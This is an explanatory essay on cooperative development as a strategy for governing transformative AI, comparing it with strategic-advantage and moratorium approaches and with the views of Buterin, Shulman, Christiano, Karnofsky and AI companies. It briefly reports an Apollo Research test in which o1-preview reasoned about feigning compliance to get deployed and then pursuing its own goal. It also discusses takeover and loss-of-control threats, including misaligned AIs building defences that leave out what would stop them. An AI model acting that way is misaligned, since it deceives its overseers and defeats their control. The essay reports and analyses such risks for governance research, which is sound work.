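# Cooperative Development as a Strategy for Governing Transformative AI

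## What is cooperative development, and what is it meant to prevent?

Cooperative development is a strategy for governing transformative AI (TAI), defined here as AI that can replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task, including AI research. Under this strategy, several companies keep building advanced AI, and no single company or state gains control of all of it. National and international rules favour the more careful companies, which use their lead to strengthen the world's defences before dangerous versions of the technology reach careless or malicious people.

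Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024) described cooperative development under that name in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* and compared it with two alternatives. Under strategic advantage, one state or alliance, usually the United States and its allies, races to build aligned TAI first and then holds a dominant position. Under a global moratorium, states jointly halt or slow AI development above a set level of capability. They think most advocacy and research on AI governance is based on one of these three strategies, often implicitly.

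### The basic concepts

The remote-worker test covers any work a person can do on a computer, including programming, design, analysis, correspondence, and the research that produces better AI. It doesn't require a robot body. The timeline is the time left until systems that can pass this test exist. Martin and his co-authors call it short if it is under 5 years, medium from 5 to 20, and long beyond that.

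Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers intend, reliably enough that people can trust it with power. This is narrower than making AI good, since a criminal's aligned system would serve the criminal. Researchers disagree widely about how hard alignment will be. Martin (2023), in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, proposed a scale of difficulty from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, current methods are enough, mainly training a model on human judgements of its answers. At levels 4 to 7, developers need techniques that are still experimental, such as tools that search a model's internal workings for signs of deception. From level 8 they need fundamentally new approaches, and at level 10 no approach works.

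The sequel, *How Difficult is AI Alignment?*, separates the alignment problem from what it calls the deployment problem. Solving the alignment problem means building systems that can make the world safer and that people can trust to do so, while the deployment problem is whether anyone then uses them that way. Cooperative development mostly addresses the deployment problem, although its rules are also meant to make developers do the alignment work.

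Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from human level, or slightly below it, to far above it. It could be fast because AI can help to build AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a feedback loop in which each generation of AI helps to engineer the next, which is then better at AI engineering. Similar loops are possible in chip design and manufacture. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. They also report the sceptics' reply that brilliant ideas still have to pass through procurement and production, which are harder to speed up.

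Lead time is the gap between a responsible developer reaching a capability and a careless or malicious actor reaching it. If a careful company trains a model that can design new pathogens, and an equivalent is free for anyone to download eighteen months later, the lead time is eighteen months. The world has that long to prepare vaccines, filters and screening systems before anyone can get such a model.

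How much those months help depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to cause harm with a technology compared with preventing that harm. A modest lead helps a lot if stopping an attack takes only slightly more resources than launching it, but even a long lead may not be enough if one attacker can undo the work of thousands of defenders.

### Three dangers

Martin and his co-authors intend all three strategies to prevent misaligned AI, catastrophic misuse, and conflict between great powers. They do not claim that any strategy would solve every social or economic problem TAI could bring.

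The danger of misaligned AI is that developers build a powerful system with goals they did not intend and cannot correct it in time. *How Difficult is AI Alignment?* describes an early laboratory example. In 2024 the testing organisation Apollo Research instructed OpenAI's o1-preview model to pursue a given goal above all else. In one scenario the model wrote in its reasoning that it should choose the option its testers favoured so that it would be deployed, then work towards its own goal. The article treats this as limited evidence, because the testers had set out to provoke the behaviour and had left out many ordinary safeguards. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, Barnett and Scher (2025) regard loss of control as the default result of building superhuman AI soon, and human extinction as the likely consequence.

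Catastrophic misuse can happen without misalignment, when an AI system follows the orders of someone who wants to release a virus or bring down a power grid. Such misuse is hard to contain because AI spreads more easily than earlier dangerous technologies. *AI Governance Needs a Theory of Victory*, a post from the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that a nuclear weapon remains difficult to build even after someone else has built one, whereas a thief can copy a trained model and its developer may decide to publish it.

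Rendall and his colleagues describe several ways that fear of what a rival is about to gain could lead great powers to war. A race speeds up military AI and shortens the time for decisions in a crisis, which could tempt a weaker state to automate the launch of its nuclear weapons. AI capability is also harder to measure than a missile arsenal, so each side may believe it would win. And some analysts worry that advanced AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or make a leak-proof missile defence possible, either of which would cancel the enemy's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts. Even if he is right, a state that believes its deterrent is about to fail may be quick to fire.

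A strategy of racing could also cause the war it was supposed to avert. Katzke, who co-wrote the typology, takes this view. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), published in the same month, argues that the assumptions which might lead the United States to race for superintelligence also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous. It argues that racing heightens the risks of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy.

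Martin and his co-authors also worry about what could come after these three dangers. A government or company that used TAI to defeat every threat could also make itself impossible to remove. They therefore rank the outcomes they want to avoid, and this ranking shapes much of cooperative development. They most want to avoid extinction and a permanent future in which suffering outweighs flourishing. Next they want to avoid a lasting authoritarian order, even one that is safe and tolerable for most people. Lower on the list, they would rather not fix even good values in place forever, since later generations may learn better ones.

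### Where the three strategies came from

Martin, Bullock and Katzke drew their three strategies from a review of the literature on AI governance and from discussions with experts. The strategies closely match three "theories of victory" that Convergence Analysis, where Katzke is a researcher, had identified. *AI Governance Needs a Theory of Victory* borrows the phrase from warfare. A theory of victory for AI consists of a desirable end state and a plausible account of how to reach it. In that end state, the risk of an existential catastrophe must be negligible, either permanently or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully. A low risk is not enough, because any risk that persists year after year makes a catastrophe nearly certain eventually.

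The post describes three candidates. The first is an indefinite moratorium. The second is an "AI Leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that can enforce safety on everyone else. The third is defensive acceleration, whose end state is a world where defensive uses of AI stay permanently ahead of offensive ones. This third idea goes back to at least 2002, when Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued for steering the order in which technologies arrive. Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors developed the argument in 2022. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the AI version its present name, often shortened to d/acc.

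Martin, Bullock and Katzke present their strategies as more concrete than theories of victory. A strategy is a set of things to do now and over the next several years, and it may lead to one of these end states. Cooperative development is the counterpart of defensive acceleration but includes more. The earlier post questioned defensive acceleration because profit-seeking companies have no particular reason to put protective technology first. It proposed government funding for defensive research, financial incentives for companies to pursue it, and bans on some offensive technologies. Cooperative development has the same aim and also relies on governments to promote defensive work.

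Barnett and Scher, who name the work of Martin and his co-authors as among the closest to their own, divide the options differently. They distinguish an international halt, a national project by the United States, a lightly regulated market, and a standoff in which countries hold AI back by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. They have no separate category for cooperative development. They discuss defensive acceleration under the lightly regulated market, as a possible way to fix its problems, but doubt that it would work. The omission shows that not everyone sees a stable position between the market and state control.

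### The definition, piece by piece

Under cooperative development, several developers remain at the frontier. Martin and his co-authors want a distributed defence, in which multiple aligned systems protect against misaligned or misused ones, so that if one fails, the others still work. They don't specify how many developers there should be. In the tightest version, a few favoured companies work closely with a government, which they call soft nationalisation. In the loosest, many companies compete and the state mainly asks for transparency and accountability.

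Unlike ordinary product safety rules, these rules should not only make AI safer but also help trustworthy, careful developers stay ahead in capability. The authors mention transparency requirements, outside assessments and measures to get defensive technology built. How strict the rules must be depends on the difficulty of alignment, the offence-defence balance, the number of bad actors and the state of international politics. The authors expect dangerous capabilities to spread eventually whatever regulators do, so the rules should lengthen the lead time and don't have to contain the technology for ever.

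Developers put defence first. Protective work includes automated alignment research, countermeasures against engineered viruses, better cyberdefence, and defensive weapons. It also includes using trustworthy AI to fill profitable roles in the economy before less trustworthy AI takes them, which leaves a dangerous system fewer ways to gain money and influence. *How Difficult is AI Alignment?* calls protective jobs like these "high-impact tasks" and calls systems that people can trust to do them "protective transformative AI". An older idea in the field was that one aligned system would end the danger with one decisive act, but high-impact tasks can be many and modest, each lowering the risk a little. Because defence comes first, supporters would back an early and enormous build-out of computing power only if it sped up defence enough to make up for the lost preparation time.

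During takeoff, events may move faster than officials can follow, so cooperative development includes AI advisers that forecast the consequences of policies, judge the intentions of adversaries and help to defuse disputes. These advisers could eventually be far better than any person at such work, but people would keep the authority to decide for as long as possible. Martin and his co-authors consider this more important under cooperative development than in a single national project. When several actors compete, each has a reason to hand decisions to faster machines because the others might, and it may take an international agreement to stop them all.

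Society at large has to adopt the defences. An attacker needs only a technology that works, but defenders also have to get hospitals, banks, water companies and ministries to install the protection, by lawful and mostly voluntary means. A security tool used only by the company that built it protects only that company. The authors therefore say that success requires enough time after the first aligned transformative AI for such systems to spread widely, and that a gradual takeoff suits the strategy best.

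Under cooperative development, nobody tries to produce a singleton, by which Martin and his co-authors mean a single AI power with a strategic advantage over all others. The term comes from Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), which defines it more broadly as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. Bostrom saw a large benefit in such an order, because it would have the power to end arms races and other failures of coordination. He also saw the drawback that everything would depend on that one order. When a single state goes wrong, rivals may overtake it, its people may leave, and reformers can follow the example of better-run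 countries, but none of these remedies works against a bad singleton.

Under Bostrom's definition, cooperative development could itself produce a singleton if the international rules became binding enough and every state obeyed them. The narrower usage avoids this problem because it refers to one AI project dominating all the others. The strategy is meant to prevent that dominance, and strong common rules are compatible with preventing it.

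### Why "business as usual"?

Martin and his co-authors describe cooperative development as an evolved "business as usual" strategy. They mean that it relies on the ways societies normally absorb a new technology: companies build it, regulators set standards, buyers adopt it, and international bodies try to keep the rules compatible. When they wrote, companies already had reporting requirements, Britain and the United States had founded institutes to test AI systems, and governments were holding regular summits on AI. The partnerships between states and companies that would build defensive AI were still missing. The authors saw deploying protective technology ahead of the threat as the strategy's only new element, and everything else as an expansion of what existed. They therefore judged it the easiest of the three strategies to enact, leaving aside how likely it was to succeed.

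That judgement dates from December 2024. In 2026, Rendall and his colleagues quoted the Trump administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning an AI race with China. If that is business as usual, cooperative development is a bigger departure from it than the 2024 judgement implied.

### Where its neighbours begin

Like cooperative development, an unregulated market in which five companies race to build TAI has several developers and no singleton. But it lacks rules that favour careful companies, and nobody is responsible for building defences first or getting them adopted. A company that spends a year on safety falls a year behind. Barnett and Scher rate their lightly regulated scenario as high risk for both loss of control and misuse. They think it could not last, because governments will step in once AI matters enough to their armies and economies.

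The boundary is still blurred, even in Martin and his co-authors' own account. They write that if developers happen to be responsible and takeoff is slow, legal liability and voluntary commitments may be enough, without a deliberate programme of defence. Cooperative development would then be a market constrained by liability law and developers' own commitments.

A single international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI would not be cooperative development, even if it followed strict rules, built defences first, advised governments and shared the results with the world. Cooperative development requires several developers and rules out dominance by one. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on failures of coordination, considers such a consortium as a way to end competition between developers, but warns that its power may become permanent and that it would have no rivals to guard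 against misuse. The paper adds that major powers distrust one another too deeply to agree easily on who would run it. In Convergence Analysis's scheme, the laboratory would be an AI Leviathan formed by consent.

The unclear cases here are those close to monopoly. Soft nationalisation with three companies is cooperative development, but a partnership between one company and a ministry is hard to describe that way. Where the developers are based also matters. Martin and his co-authors warn that if all the leading developers are in the United States and there is no international coordination, a domestic cooperative effort can turn into strategic advantage in practice, especially if the government ends up controlling the systems that the partnerships produce.

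The last similar strategy is a treaty that only halts training. Like cooperative development, it creates no singleton and relies on international rules, though perhaps stricter ones than cooperative development needs. But it does not provide the aligned TAI that is supposed to defend against threats, and without that TAI there is no point in having a lead. Barnett and Scher, who favour such a halt, concede that it delays the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy.

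A moratorium can overlap with cooperative development. Some proposals for a moratorium would use the pause to build defences with weaker AI and later resume development under common rules, while cooperative development can tighten into controls on the most capable models. Martin and his co-authors count California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI that failed in 2024, as a cooperative measure, but they note that it would have worked as a moratorium if companies had been unable to show that their models were safe. A usable test is whether anyone builds the most capable systems that developers could build in the meantime. Under cooperative development, developers build these systems carefully and use them for defence, which a pure halt would prevent.

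### Claimed benefits and stated assumptions

The first benefit Martin and his co-authors mention is that cooperative development spreads power. If several groups control aligned systems, there is no single point of failure, and a permanent authoritarian order becomes much less likely. They expect international cooperation to reduce both the incentive for war and the pressure to cut corners on safety. Outside groups could more easily examine the leading models than if a government developed them in secret. Society would also keep receiving the economic and medical benefits of AI, which a moratorium would delay. Finally, a government that starts with cooperation can later switch to a halt or a national race, but one that starts by racing will struggle to win back the trust that cooperation needs. For that reason, they treat cooperative development as the default wherever it can work, which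 they think depends mainly on the timeline and the difficulty of alignment.

They are frank that it may not work, and they name the conditions:

- Defensive technology must roughly keep pace with offensive technology. Since they expect dangerous capabilities to spread eventually, a large and lasting advantage for attackers would defeat the strategy.
- If one developer or state breaks its commitments and races ahead, either the others can enforce the rules or the defences are ready in time.
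- Competition among developers does not wear down their standards of safety. The authors accept this risk in exchange for a lower risk of concentrated power.
- Regulation and partnerships with government are enough to get alignment done. At moderate difficulty this requires a strong safety culture at every leading developer, and institutions that can act quickly on ambiguous evidence.
- Foreign powers, China above all, engage in good faith. If they do not, restraint may hand the lead to an authoritarian or reckless competitor.
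- Takeoff leaves time for regulators to learn and for defences to spread. The authors think a faster takeoff survivable with the help of AI advisers, but more perilous.

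## Who supports it, and do they support the same thing?

Martin, Bullock and Katzke name Vitalik Buterin, Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano, Holden Karnofsky and the AI company Anthropic as supporters of cooperative development. The supporters did not coin the label, which appeared in December 2024, after most of the writing that puts them on the list. Buterin did not use it when he restated his views at length a month later. The list is a judgement about whose ideas resemble the strategy, and some ideas resemble it much more than others.

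### Defence without a centre

Buterin set out defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He was responding to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen and to "effective accelerationism", a movement that wants all technology to develop faster. Buterin shares most of their enthusiasm and is uneasy about slowing technology at all. But he thinks its direction matters as much as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone won't lead it in the right direction. The ozone layer, for example, is recovering because governments agreed to protect it. He uses the "d" to stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential.

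He sorts defensive technology into four kinds:

- Large-scale physical defence includes missile shields, but he thinks resilient infrastructure is more neglected. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains, so he wants communities that can manage without long ones.
- Biological defence means air filtering, ultraviolet light that makes indoor air safer, monitoring of wastewater, and a system that could go from detecting a pandemic to supplying locally made vaccines within a month.
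- Cyber defence covers attacks where everyone can agree who the attacker is. Buterin's examples include secure chips in phones and zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove that they are citizens of a country without revealing which citizens they are.
- Information defence covers cases where reasonable people may disagree about who the attacker is, as with misinformation. He admires Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that displays corrections approved by users across the political spectrum.

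His distrust of central control rests partly on history. He argues that Switzerland could give its cantons great power partly because its mountains make it hard to invade, whereas the open Eurasian steppe led to centralised rule. In his view, people who can easily defend themselves can govern themselves without a protector, while those who are easy to attack tend to end up under whoever is strongest. He fears that AI will remove an old limit on tyranny, the ruler's limited attention. If 500 employees at OpenAI can serve over a hundred million customers, a political elite of 500 might control a country with similar tools.

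The strategy needs several developers to stay at the frontier, and it is unclear whether Buterin would support that. In *My techno-optimism* he considers two common proposals for superintelligence, a single international consortium and a balance among many rival AIs, and worries about both. He ran nine small online polls asking whether people would rather have one body monopolise advanced AI or have everyone wait ten years for it. A majority chose delay every time, whichever company, government or international body was the proposed monopolist. His experience with Ethereum suggests that a balance among rivals doesn't maintain itself. The share of the network running on its most popular software fell from over 70% to under 45%, but only because people worked deliberately to reduce it.

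AI could be harder to balance than a computer network. In a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Buterin discussed one reason, which is that a leader's advantage widens by itself when growth is faster than exponential. Suppose two developers follow the same path, one of them a year behind. If capability grows exponentially, the leader stays ahead by a constant factor. If the leader's capability grows in proportion to 1/(T − t), where t is the date in years and T is the date at which the formula goes to infinity, it is (T − t + 1)/(T − t) times the follower's. That ratio is 1.1 ten years before T, 2 one year before, and 11 a tenth of a year before. No real process reaches infinity, but with growth like this a tolerable lead could become a decisive one without anyone cheating.

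Buterin's preferred approach in 2023 was to merge people with machines, starting with tools that keep a person involved at each step and progressing to brain-computer interfaces. Martin and his co-authors include nothing like this in their strategy.

Buterin is also more specific than they are about who should pay for defence. Balvi, a fund he helped create from a cryptocurrency windfall, requires its projects to be open source, meaning that anyone may inspect and reuse the work. Private investors can also help. When 80,000 Hours released his interview, it advertised a start-up programme for founders interested in defensive technology, which covered twelve weeks of living expenses and gave the organisers an option to invest $250,000. But open defensive work often has no natural business model, so Buterin proposes "deep funding", in which human jurors compare a small sample of projects and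 competing AI models extend the jurors' judgements to the rest. This would let a fund assess thousands of obscure contributions, though somebody would still have to provide the money.

### When building defences is too slow

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) addressed what he considered the most compelling objection to his first essay: if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there isn't time to build all these defences, so somebody also has to slow the dangerous work. He accepted that he had offered no specific way to do this.

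Buterin was wary of ordinary regulation. California's failed bill SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. He thought critics were wrong to call the bill a threat to open source, but he saw the threshold as a rule suited only to its time. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a leading model for a reported $6 million. He also expected governments to exempt their own armed forces, which he considered the most likely source of a catastrophe.

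His first proposal was that courts could hold users, developers and the companies that offer AI as a service liable for the damage it causes. More unusually, he would extend liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over in a catastrophic attack. An owner who neglected a data centre's security would then be partly liable for what the AI did with its computers, which would give every owner a reason to install defences.

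If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that needs new signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one with no military ties. The signatures would work for every device or for none, so officials could not quietly exempt an army or a favoured company. The scheme would not cover consumer computers.

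Martin and his co-authors had placed Buterin at the hands-off end of cooperative development, where the state contributes only regulation and incentives. A month later, Buterin described a switch that could stop nearly all of the world's large-scale AI. He still regards a long halt as unstable, because whoever finds deniable ways to advance will get ahead, and he expects that whatever needs a supercomputer now will run on a laptop in about five years. The pause would buy time for defences to spread. Lead time serves the same purpose in cooperative development, but his pause would stop careful developers along with careless ones.

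Buterin also wants limits to apply to every country "on an equal footing". He criticises export controls on chips as a policy of trusting only one's own side. He rejects the proposal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States race to a decisive advantage and then make China accept limits. He thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralisation.

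In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) applied these ideas to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, in which developers build superhuman AI by 2027 and humanity reaches either utopia or annihilation by 2030. He questioned the assumption that the only way forward is to build one aligned AI hegemon and make sure it wins. He would "armor the sheep", putting more effort into making potential victims harder to attack than into hunting every attacker.

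Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed with Buterin about the hegemon but disagreed about the sheep. He pointed out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because it isn't feasible to put everyone in body armour. He also doubted that independent defenders would exist. If the most capable AIs are misaligned and their owners trust them, those AIs will develop the defences and can leave out whatever would stop them. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, replied that an AI that withheld an important idea would risk exposure if human experts later thought of it. Buterin concedes that his case is stronger if timelines are longer than in AI 2027. I think Kokotajlo's objection is the harder one to answer, since defences built by the attacker protect nobody, but it applies only if every leading AI is misaligned or the aligned ones are too far behind.

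Buterin has not changed sides since. In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), he debated Guillaume Verdon, a founder of effective accelerationism, about whether anyone can or should steer AI progress. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discussed "sanctuary technology", systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom.

### AI advice for governments

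Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed accounts of how superhuman AI might change the world, starts from the state, which Buterin distrusts. He set out his views in a two-part interview with 80,000 Hours in mid-2024. The first part is *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, and the second covers government and politics.

His main example in that second part, also from 80,000 Hours, is Covid-19. In it, a government wants a vaccine as soon as possible and has an AI adviser whose competence and honesty nobody seriously doubts. The adviser could show where the government's own procedures were delaying the vaccine, and predict how much sooner it would arrive if ministers replaced a particular official or cancelled a particular rule. Shulman thinks many self-defeating policies survive because people can't see clearly how much harm they do. If ministers had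 a trusted forecast, they could no longer plead ignorance, and voters could use it to hold them accountable.

This is a different kind of defence from an air filter or a secure chip because it improves the institution that has to buy them. Martin and his co-authors take their emphasis on AI decision support largely from this line of thought, along with Shulman's support for biodefence and stronger cybersecurity.

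Shulman takes seriously the danger that a government with excellent advice and obedient AI could also become a tyranny. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and police officers, any of whom might refuse. Once AI does their work, that protection disappears unless developers train the systems to refuse unlawful orders and several independent parties can inspect them. Martin and his co-authors cite Shulman for these AI-enabled checks and balances. He and Buterin both fear concentrated power, but Shulman would rebuild constitutional safeguards inside the state, while Buterin would give individuals and communities means of protection that don't depend on the state.

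Shulman's main concern about a pause is its timing. He told 80,000 Hours that a pause would have far more impact later, and that an early one, especially if voluntary, could leave people less willing to pause when it mattered most. Near the critical period, researchers have more capable systems to study, and each month of delay holds back more progress. He therefore sees a better case for binding international controls at that stage than for companies pausing voluntarily before it. But it is hard to know when that stage has arrived, and a government that waits for unmistakable evidence may act too late.

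### Rules that tighten as AI improves

Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky have written more about restraining developers than about particular defensive technologies. Christiano worked on alignment at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), his best-known contribution to the debate about takeoff, he argued that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the economy, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is already changing it a great deal. He defined "slow takeoff" as world output doubling over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff would mean growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has managed in recent decades. Governments would see enormous effects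 before the most dangerous systems arrived, and could respond with regulation and defence.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, endorsed policies under which a developer promises to strengthen its safeguards as its models become more capable, and to stop development if it can't. He did not think these policies were a substitute for law, because some developers will refuse to adopt them, others will adopt weak ones, and the public should demand more safety than companies would choose. He valued voluntary policies partly because he expected them to make effective regulation more likely, and said he would have serious reservations if they made it harder.

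He also wrote that a durable, global and well-enforced pause on both training and computing hardware production would reduce the risk further. He judged it politically difficult and costly, and did not want it to be the only option. He was less sure about a pause in the West alone, because it could push development into countries with laxer rules and be followed by a rapid catch-up on better hardware. He therefore supports cooperative development largely because it is more feasible, and would go further if the world were united on reducing catastrophic risk.

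Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, developed a similar approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in 2024. An if-then commitment has the form "if an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place", with development or release delayed if necessary. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure customers couldn't easily get that guidance. People who disagree about how soon such a model will exist can still agree on what should happen if it does. A sceptic gives up little by accepting, because if the capability never appears, the developer has to do little more than test for it.

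He hoped such commitments would begin as company policies, become common standards, and eventually gain the force of law. Their weak point is the condition that triggers them, because someone has to test for the capability, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to read an ambiguous result as negative.

Karnofsky sees some role for competition. In *Racing Through a Minefield* (2022), he wrote that careful developers must move slowly enough to avoid disaster yet fast enough to stay ahead of careless ones. But in *Making the Best of the Most Important Century* (2021), he warned that people are too easily drawn to helping the good side win and neglect outcomes that are bad for everyone. In 2023 he wrote that if the choice were his alone, the world would pause. Martin and his co-authors cite him for his scenario "Success without Dignity", which describes how things could go well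 without a pause.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and has worked on its responsible scaling policy. He is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. The endorsements on the list are therefore not all independent of one another.

### Where they differ

| | Who builds the defences | Role of the state | What other countries must do | Is racing ever justified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
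| **Buterin** | Open-source projects, start-ups and funders | Liability law, and a shared switch for AI hardware if that fails | Accept the same limits as everyone else | He rejects racing for dominance |
| **Shulman** | Developers and governments, helped by AI advisers | Large, with new checks on its power | Join binding controls near the critical period | He opposes early voluntary pauses but looks to joint controls later |
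| **Christiano** | He concentrates on safeguards around the models themselves | Rules stricter than companies would choose | Ideally, join a pause that includes hardware | He doubts a Western pause would help, which is not a case for racing |
| **Karnofsky** | Careful developers, working with governments | Turns company commitments into standards and then law | Adopt similar commitments | Careful developers may need to stay ahead, but he warns against a race |
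| **Anthropic** | Frontier developers and democratic governments | Transparency law, export controls and security work | Allies join a coalition; China loses access to chips | Yes, for democracies against autocracies |

All five want defenses against dangerous capabilities to arrive before the capabilities do. They disagree most about how to treat other countries. Buterin's equal limits and Anthropic's export controls are close to opposites, and a government could not fully adopt both. Their domestic proposals are more compatible, since one country could have liability law, if-then commitments and AI advisers at the same time.

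### Does Anthropic belong on the list?

Martin and his co-authors link Anthropic to cooperative development on the basis of a checklist by Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher who was giving his own view. Anthropic's chief executive had published something quite different two months before their typology appeared.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies. The coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and would offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, its opponents would become isolated and would eventually be better off giving up the contest and accepting the same bargain. Amodei hoped that even a temporary lead could become a durable advantage.

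Amodei's proposal is strategic advantage by the typology's definition. It is milder than some versions because private companies keep developing the technology and the coalition is open to new members, but China enters the agreement only after it has lost.

Anthropic's policy has followed the same line. In 2025 the company urged the US government to keep and strengthen its controls on chip exports, and Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls could decide whether China matched the United States in AI. Such controls can also allow more caution. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that holding autocracies back for a few years would give democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully. This applies the idea of lead time to countries instead of companies. It only works if the leading companies slow down, but each of them still has American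 rivals.

Within the United States, Anthropic fits the strategy much better. It publishes commitments that tie its safeguards to its models' capabilities, and in 2025 it endorsed California's SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks.

Anthropic's international position has also moved. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), it reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May, and called for the option of a slowdown that all sides could verify. A verifiable slowdown needs China's agreement while China is still competing, whereas the entente postpones that agreement until the contest is over. Amodei's September 2026 essay on pacing the frontier then included global cooperation among its steps. But calling for the option of a slowdown doesn't commit Anthropic to slowing down or require it to drop its support for export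 controls.

On this evidence, Anthropic was wrongly classified in December 2024, at least on international policy, but fits the classification better in 2026. It now seems to have two strategies, keeping democracies ahead and preparing an agreement under which everyone could slow down. These can be compatible if the lead is used to get the agreement, but they conflict if trying to keep the lead convinces China that the offer of an agreement is insincere.

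### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Martin and his co-authors leave Anthropic's two main rivals off the list, although OpenAI once made the most cooperative promise of any developer. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried about a late race without time for safety. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would judge both the rival's values and its chances, so it can always find a reason to say the condition has not been met.

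In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested an international agency for superintelligence, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. By 2025 the company was telling the US government that American AI had to prevail over China's. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development.

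Google DeepMind has been similarly divided. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has suggested an international research centre for the last steps towards general AI, alongside a body to monitor unsafe projects. A single centre would be closer to the consortium that Buterin distrusts than to cooperative development. Yet in February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, Hassabis and a Google colleague wrote that democracies should lead in AI. In September 2026 Google and OpenAI both signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord does not cover developers in other countries.

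## How does Karnofsky's "Success without Dignity" reach a good outcome?

In "Success without Dignity," a scenario Holden Karnofsky published in 2023, companies build AI about as capable as people, find it fairly easy to keep safe, and then use enormous numbers of these systems to help with the more dangerous AI that follows. Society handles all this badly, but humanity keeps control anyway, partly through luck. Martin, Bullock and Katzke cite the scenario as an illustration of cooperative development. Karnofsky wrote it to answer people who think an AI takeover is almost inevitable, not as a plan for cooperative development or any other strategy.

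### Nearcasting and "dignity"

The scenario is a nearcast, Karnofsky's word for an attempt to answer strategic questions about TAI by assuming that it arrives in a world much like today's. He adapted the word from "nowcasting", such as estimating who would win an election if it were held today. He compares nearcasting to asking which way a ship is pointing now, which is easier than asking where it will end up. Nearcasting also focuses on the worlds where TAI comes soon, which have the least time to prepare.

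Nearcasting assumes that TAI is close and the world has barely changed, which implies that the remaining change will be very abrupt. Karnofsky thought reality would probably be more gradual. He also expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects later. One reader complained that the name lends the method credibility by resembling "nowcasting", which has a track record.

The word "dignity" in Karnofsky's title comes from a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the post, dated 1 April 2022, he wrote that humanity was very unlikely to solve alignment in time and should aim to "die with dignity". The date confused some readers, but according to a clarification Yudkowsky endorsed, only the title and one of the post's answers were jokes.

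Yudkowsky measured dignity in humanity's log odds of survival. If p is the probability of survival, the odds are p/(1 − p), and doubling the odds adds one bit of dignity. One bit raises a 1 in 1,000 chance to about 2 in 1,000, and a 1 in 2 chance to 2 in 3. A graph of probability against log odds is an S-shaped "logistic success curve", nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. He placed humanity far down the flat lower end, where even excellent work hardly changes the probability.

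Some readers accepted the estimate but disliked the advice. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* grants, for the sake of argument, that humanity is probably doomed and should maximise its log odds of survival, but objects that the "dignity" mindset is too depressing to help anyone do so. Karnofsky disagrees with the estimate itself, because he doesn't think humanity is stuck with near-zero odds of survival.

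### What he claims

Karnofsky claims that humanity has a "nontrivial" chance, meaning above 10%, of avoiding AI takeover even in a "minimal-dignity" future. In such a future, the communities and research fields concerned with existential risk from misaligned AI hardly grow in size or influence, and they discover nothing very surprising. Ordinary commercial work on safety can continue, such as a company making its models more honest because it fears lawsuits.

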